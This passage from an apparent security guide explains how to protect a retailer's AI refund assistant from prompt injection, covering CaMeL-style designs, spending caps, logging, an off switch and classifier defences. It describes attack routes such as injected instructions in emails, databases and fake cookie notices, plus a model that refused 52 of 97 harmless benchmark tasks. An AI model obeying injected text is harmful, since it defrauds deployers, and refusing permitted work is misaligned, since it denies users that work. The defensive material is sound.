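The retailer's employees should see the order, the amount, the delivery record and the customer's past refunds, all taken directly from the retailer's databases. A summary written by the assistant would be a poor basis for approval, since a fooled model might write that a supervisor had already agreed.

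Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest three levels of control to reduce the number of requests for approval. An agent could read non-sensitive data after a basic check. It would need a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and stricter approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as a bank transfer. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and did not test this scheme on users, but it reserves people's attention for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

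### Spending limits, logs and an off switch

The retailer needs a cap on its total refunds as well as a limit on each one. A limit per customer helps only until the attacker opens more accounts. The payment software must enforce the cap, because a cap written in the system prompt is an instruction that an attacker can try to override.

Rate limits slow attacks and give staff time to notice them. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) recommends applying them to the requests an agent receives and the calls it makes. It also describes a circuit breaker, which stops an application from calling a model provider whose service is failing. The retailer could similarly pause refunds when unusually many requests arrive in an hour, although a patient attacker would stay just below the threshold.

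Logs can shorten an attack, though they do not prevent it. Amazon's CloudTrail service records who called a model or changed a guardrail, but not the model's inputs or outputs. The retailer needs Bedrock's model invocation logs for those. It should match these logs with its own payment records so that staff can trace a suspicious refund to the email that caused it. The invocation logs contain shoppers' personal data, so the retailer must protect the logs too.

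An off switch should withdraw only the assistant's access to payments, by cancelling its payment key, so that it can keep answering questions while staff handle refund requests. Telling the model to stop is unreliable, and shutting down the whole service would leave customers without answers. Holding every refund for a day would let staff cancel fraudulent ones, but honest customers would wait longer.

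### Designs that keep untrusted text away from tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the model can be fooled. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
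| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and cannot use tools | Make the reading model return false information |
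| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then processes the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a query | Influence the query itself |

One case study is a furniture retailer's support chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. A filter that rejects messages unrelated to furniture is weak, because an attacker can put a question about sofas and a malicious request in the same message. It is safer to match each message to one request on an approved list and run only that request. If the chatbot has to write a reply, it can use the matched request and the result without the customer's original wording.

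Their chatbot can do only what customers can already do for themselves on the website, which removes much of the danger. The assistant in the running example has more power because it decides whether a customer deserves money.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known system of this kind. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works in five steps:

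1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
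4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

In a simple example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is already fixed, but they might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The labels mark the address as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy can block anything from being sent to it.

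The guarantee therefore applies to the system, and it holds even if malicious text controls the quarantined model's output. Tallam and Miller point out that it also depends on the privileged model receiving a trustworthy request. The retailer would have to supply that request itself and treat each customer's email as data, because passing the email to CaMeL as the user's request would let a fraudster write the instructions.

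### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo tests, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The first version of their paper gave 67%, the figure Tallam and Miller cite. Other researchers later found larger losses with most models. The table includes results from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which divided the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents.

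| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
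| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

The completion figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude the tasks it refused, including 52 of the 97 harmless ones, perhaps because it detected that they came from a security benchmark. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues used fixed attacks and ran CaMeL without its data policies.

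Most of the lost tasks in the Peters-Gill tests failed because the program had to be complete before any data had been read. An ordinary agent can fetch a second file if the first one shows that it is needed, but CaMeL can do so only if the privileged model anticipated this. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the results it must process. Stronger models generally write better programs, which explains why Fable 5 lost only about seven points.

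With GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced useful work by 13 points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that a good model makes CaMeL unnecessary, since stronger attacks have beaten every leading model. CaMeL is most valuable against attacks that no test has included, and a deployer has to weigh that protection against a definite loss of useful work.

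CaMeL is also slower. Tallam and Miller estimated that checking ten emails with the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. Somebody must write and maintain a policy for every tool, which becomes a large job in a company with hundreds of tools.

### What CaMeL does not stop

Fixing the program in advance protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use, so much of the protection depends on policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL without these checks, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

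A user can also give an attacker control by making an open-ended request. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials without policies, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any kind of instruction it found there, which defeated the system's protection. Ma and colleagues found that agents in general are most vulnerable to such requests. Against GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and 17% of the time when the user specified everything.

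False information can also send a program down the wrong planned path, which researchers call branch steering. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues demonstrated this on agents that operate a web browser in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). The agents' programs included a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers placed a fake notice in an advertisement. Clicking it took the agent to the attacker's site. In the retailer's case, a false report of a broken parcel would lead the program to the refund step in the same way.

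Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL also does not check the agent's final answer, so a summary could repeat an attacker's lie to a user who then acts on it. A program can still leak a secret indirectly, for example by fetching a web page seven times to reveal that a secret digit is 7.

Agents that are each protected can still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the entry as data. But the coordinator included the entry in a message to the agent that sent notifications, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the details to the attacker.

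### Successors to CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed that gap with multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels. It reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. The extra restriction did not lower Claude Fable 5's performance on the tasks it accepted, but GPT-4.1's task completion rate fell from 38% to 25%.

CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of every path the program could take, and a standard verification tool tests each path against rules such as "isolate a computer only after the response team approves". If a path breaks a rule, the tool shows which one, and the privileged model can rewrite the program before it has changed anything. The check sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies how loops behave.

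Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write a program in advance, with branches for the likely possibilities. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading unprotected agents.

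Other designs complete more tasks but let a few attacks succeed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the model choose each step as it goes, completed 59 and let few attacks through. Progent restricts the tools an agent may use for each request. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it completed 63% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 67% without protection, but 7.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

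### Image and fraud classifiers

A prediction service returns a label or a score and takes no actions itself, so the harm comes from what the deployer's software does with a wrong answer. Separating the service's input from its tools therefore does not help.

A service can look for attacks in the pattern of queries. Someone searching for an adversarial example usually sends many slightly different versions of one image, so the service can store a fingerprint of each query and flag close matches. In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues modified several attacks to avoid such matches, and raised their success rate against recent defences from almost zero to almost 100%. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts, or practise on a substitute model. Storing fingerprints costs money, and honest customers who submit consecutive frames of a video may trigger alarms.

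Who can monitor for the attack depends on where the fraudster tests altered photographs. If they send them to the retailer, only the retailer knows which shopper sent each one, because the provider sees them all coming from the retailer's account. If they test them through their own account with the provider, the retailer sees nothing until the finished photograph arrives.

Less detailed answers also slow an attacker down. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed far more queries when the scores were hidden, although later methods that use only labels need fewer. The retailer can also hide the label by telling every shopper only that it will review the claim. The fraudster eventually learns the outcome from whether the refund arrives, but one answer a day gives them little information. However, honest shoppers also get a less helpful explanation when the retailer rejects a claim.

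A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. Suppose a fraudster's photographs fool the retailer's classifier 10% of the time. Adding a second classifier that is fooled equally often would reduce this to 1% if the two made mistakes independently. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, and if 80% of the photographs that fool one classifier also fool the other, 8% of all the fraudster's photographs still get through. The courier's record of the parcel's condition would be a better second check, because changing pixels does not affect it. A bank could compare a fraud classifier's score with the customer's confirmation on a registered phone. Such checks take time, and sometimes the evidence is missing or wrong.

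The retailer could also have staff inspect a random 5% of approved claims. A fraudster who made 50 claims would then have about a 92% chance of facing at least one inspection. Random selection works even if the retailer does not know how the attack fools the classifier.

### The retailer's assistant, rebuilt

In the original design, one model reads the customer's email, decides whether to grant a refund and instructs the payment system. Suppose the model can order a payment of any amount to any account. The refund account holds $100,000, and the bank refills it every morning. Staff check the totals on weekday mornings, so an attack that starts after Friday's check can run for three days and take $300,000.

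The new design has these parts:

- A customer who wants a refund must log in. The software can then look up only that customer's orders.
- A model without tools reads the complaint and fills in a form with the order number, the amount and one reason from a fixed list. The form has no field for a supervisor's approval, so a claim of approval in the email has no effect.
- Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the customer, arrived within the last 30 days and has not already been refunded. It pays only the original card, and never more than the customer spent.
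- Refunds up to $50 are automatic. An employee must approve larger ones in the staff system, and together employees can approve at most $5,000 a day.
- Automatic refunds stop when they reach a total of $2,000, and only an employee can renew the allowance.
- Another model writes the reply from the completed form and the decision, without seeing the original email.

The table shows the most that automatic refunds could lose between Friday's check and Monday's.

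| Safeguard in the payment system | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| None | $300,000 |
| $50 limit on each refund | $300,000, in 6,000 refunds |
| $50 limit and a $2,000 cap that resets every morning | $6,000 |
| $50 limit and a $2,000 cap that only an employee can renew | $2,000 |

If the fraudster also fooled the employees on Friday, the loss could reach $7,000, about 2% of the original figure. This assumes that the payment software works correctly and that nobody steals an employee's login. The earlier fraud of 1,500 refunds at $40 each would stop after 50 refunds. Each refund would require a genuine order, so the fraudster could get goods for free but could not draw cash from the account. An attack on one shopper's account would expose only that shopper's orders.

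These safeguards inconvenience honest customers and staff. If automatic refunds normally total $600 a day, a quiet weekend uses $1,800 of the allowance, and during a busy one some people will have to wait until Monday. A vandal could use up the allowance to block other people's refunds. If 40 claims a day exceed $50 and each takes three minutes to review, staff spend two hours a day on approvals. They also have to investigate unusual totals before renewing the allowance, because otherwise the fraudster could take another $2,000 each time.

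The new design still cannot verify that a parcel arrived broken. A shopper who lies convincingly about a $40 lamp will probably get a refund, as they might from a human employee.

| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Limit refunds, require a login and approve large claims | Only the retailer |
| Keep the model that reads emails away from the payment system | Only the retailer |
| Withdraw the assistant's access to payments in an emergency | Only the retailer |
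| Filter emails for known attacks | The provider can supply the filter, and the retailer must configure and test it |
| Record what the model reads and writes | The retailer, using the platform's logs or its own |
| Train the model to follow fewer injected instructions | Only the model provider |
| Detect fraudsters practising on their own accounts | Only the provider |

If the model provider improved its model, fewer fraudulent claims would use up the allowance and honest customers would wait less often. The maximum loss would still be $7,000, because the retailer's own software sets it.
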